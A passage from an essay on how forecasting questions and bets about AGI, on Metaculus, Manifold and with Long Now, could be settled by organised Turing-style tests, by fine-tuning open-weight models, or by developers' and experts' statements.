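An organiser could overcome both problems. The bet already has an organiser, Long Now, and another trader on *AGI When?* thought Long Now sounded committed to holding a test in 2029. For the Metaculus questions, a university or foundation could announce a date, recruit the panel and ask the administrators in advance whether they would accept the result. Developers would then have a specific event to prepare for, and experts would know how much time they were agreeing to give.

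Organisers would not need the developer's cooperation if they used an *open-weight* model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters for others to run. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B is an example, and Meta can't withdraw every copy in the way OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5. Organisers could train such a model further to stay in character and keep the modified version private so that fraudsters could not use it. This works only if an open-weight model is good enough, and if it failed, a better closed model might still have passed. For the weak AGI question, the retrained system would also have to meet the other three requirements.

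A question can also be settled without a test. Traders on the Manifold market about weak AGI by the end of 2025 asked its creator what would happen if nobody tried the Loebner silver test. He said he would resolve the market to "yes" if he believed the system qualified and most industry experts agreed. Another trader later objected that relying on such experts was like asking a car salesman how good the car is. The weak AGI question on Metaculus has a similar weakness, because it accepts a credible statement from the developers that their system could pass.
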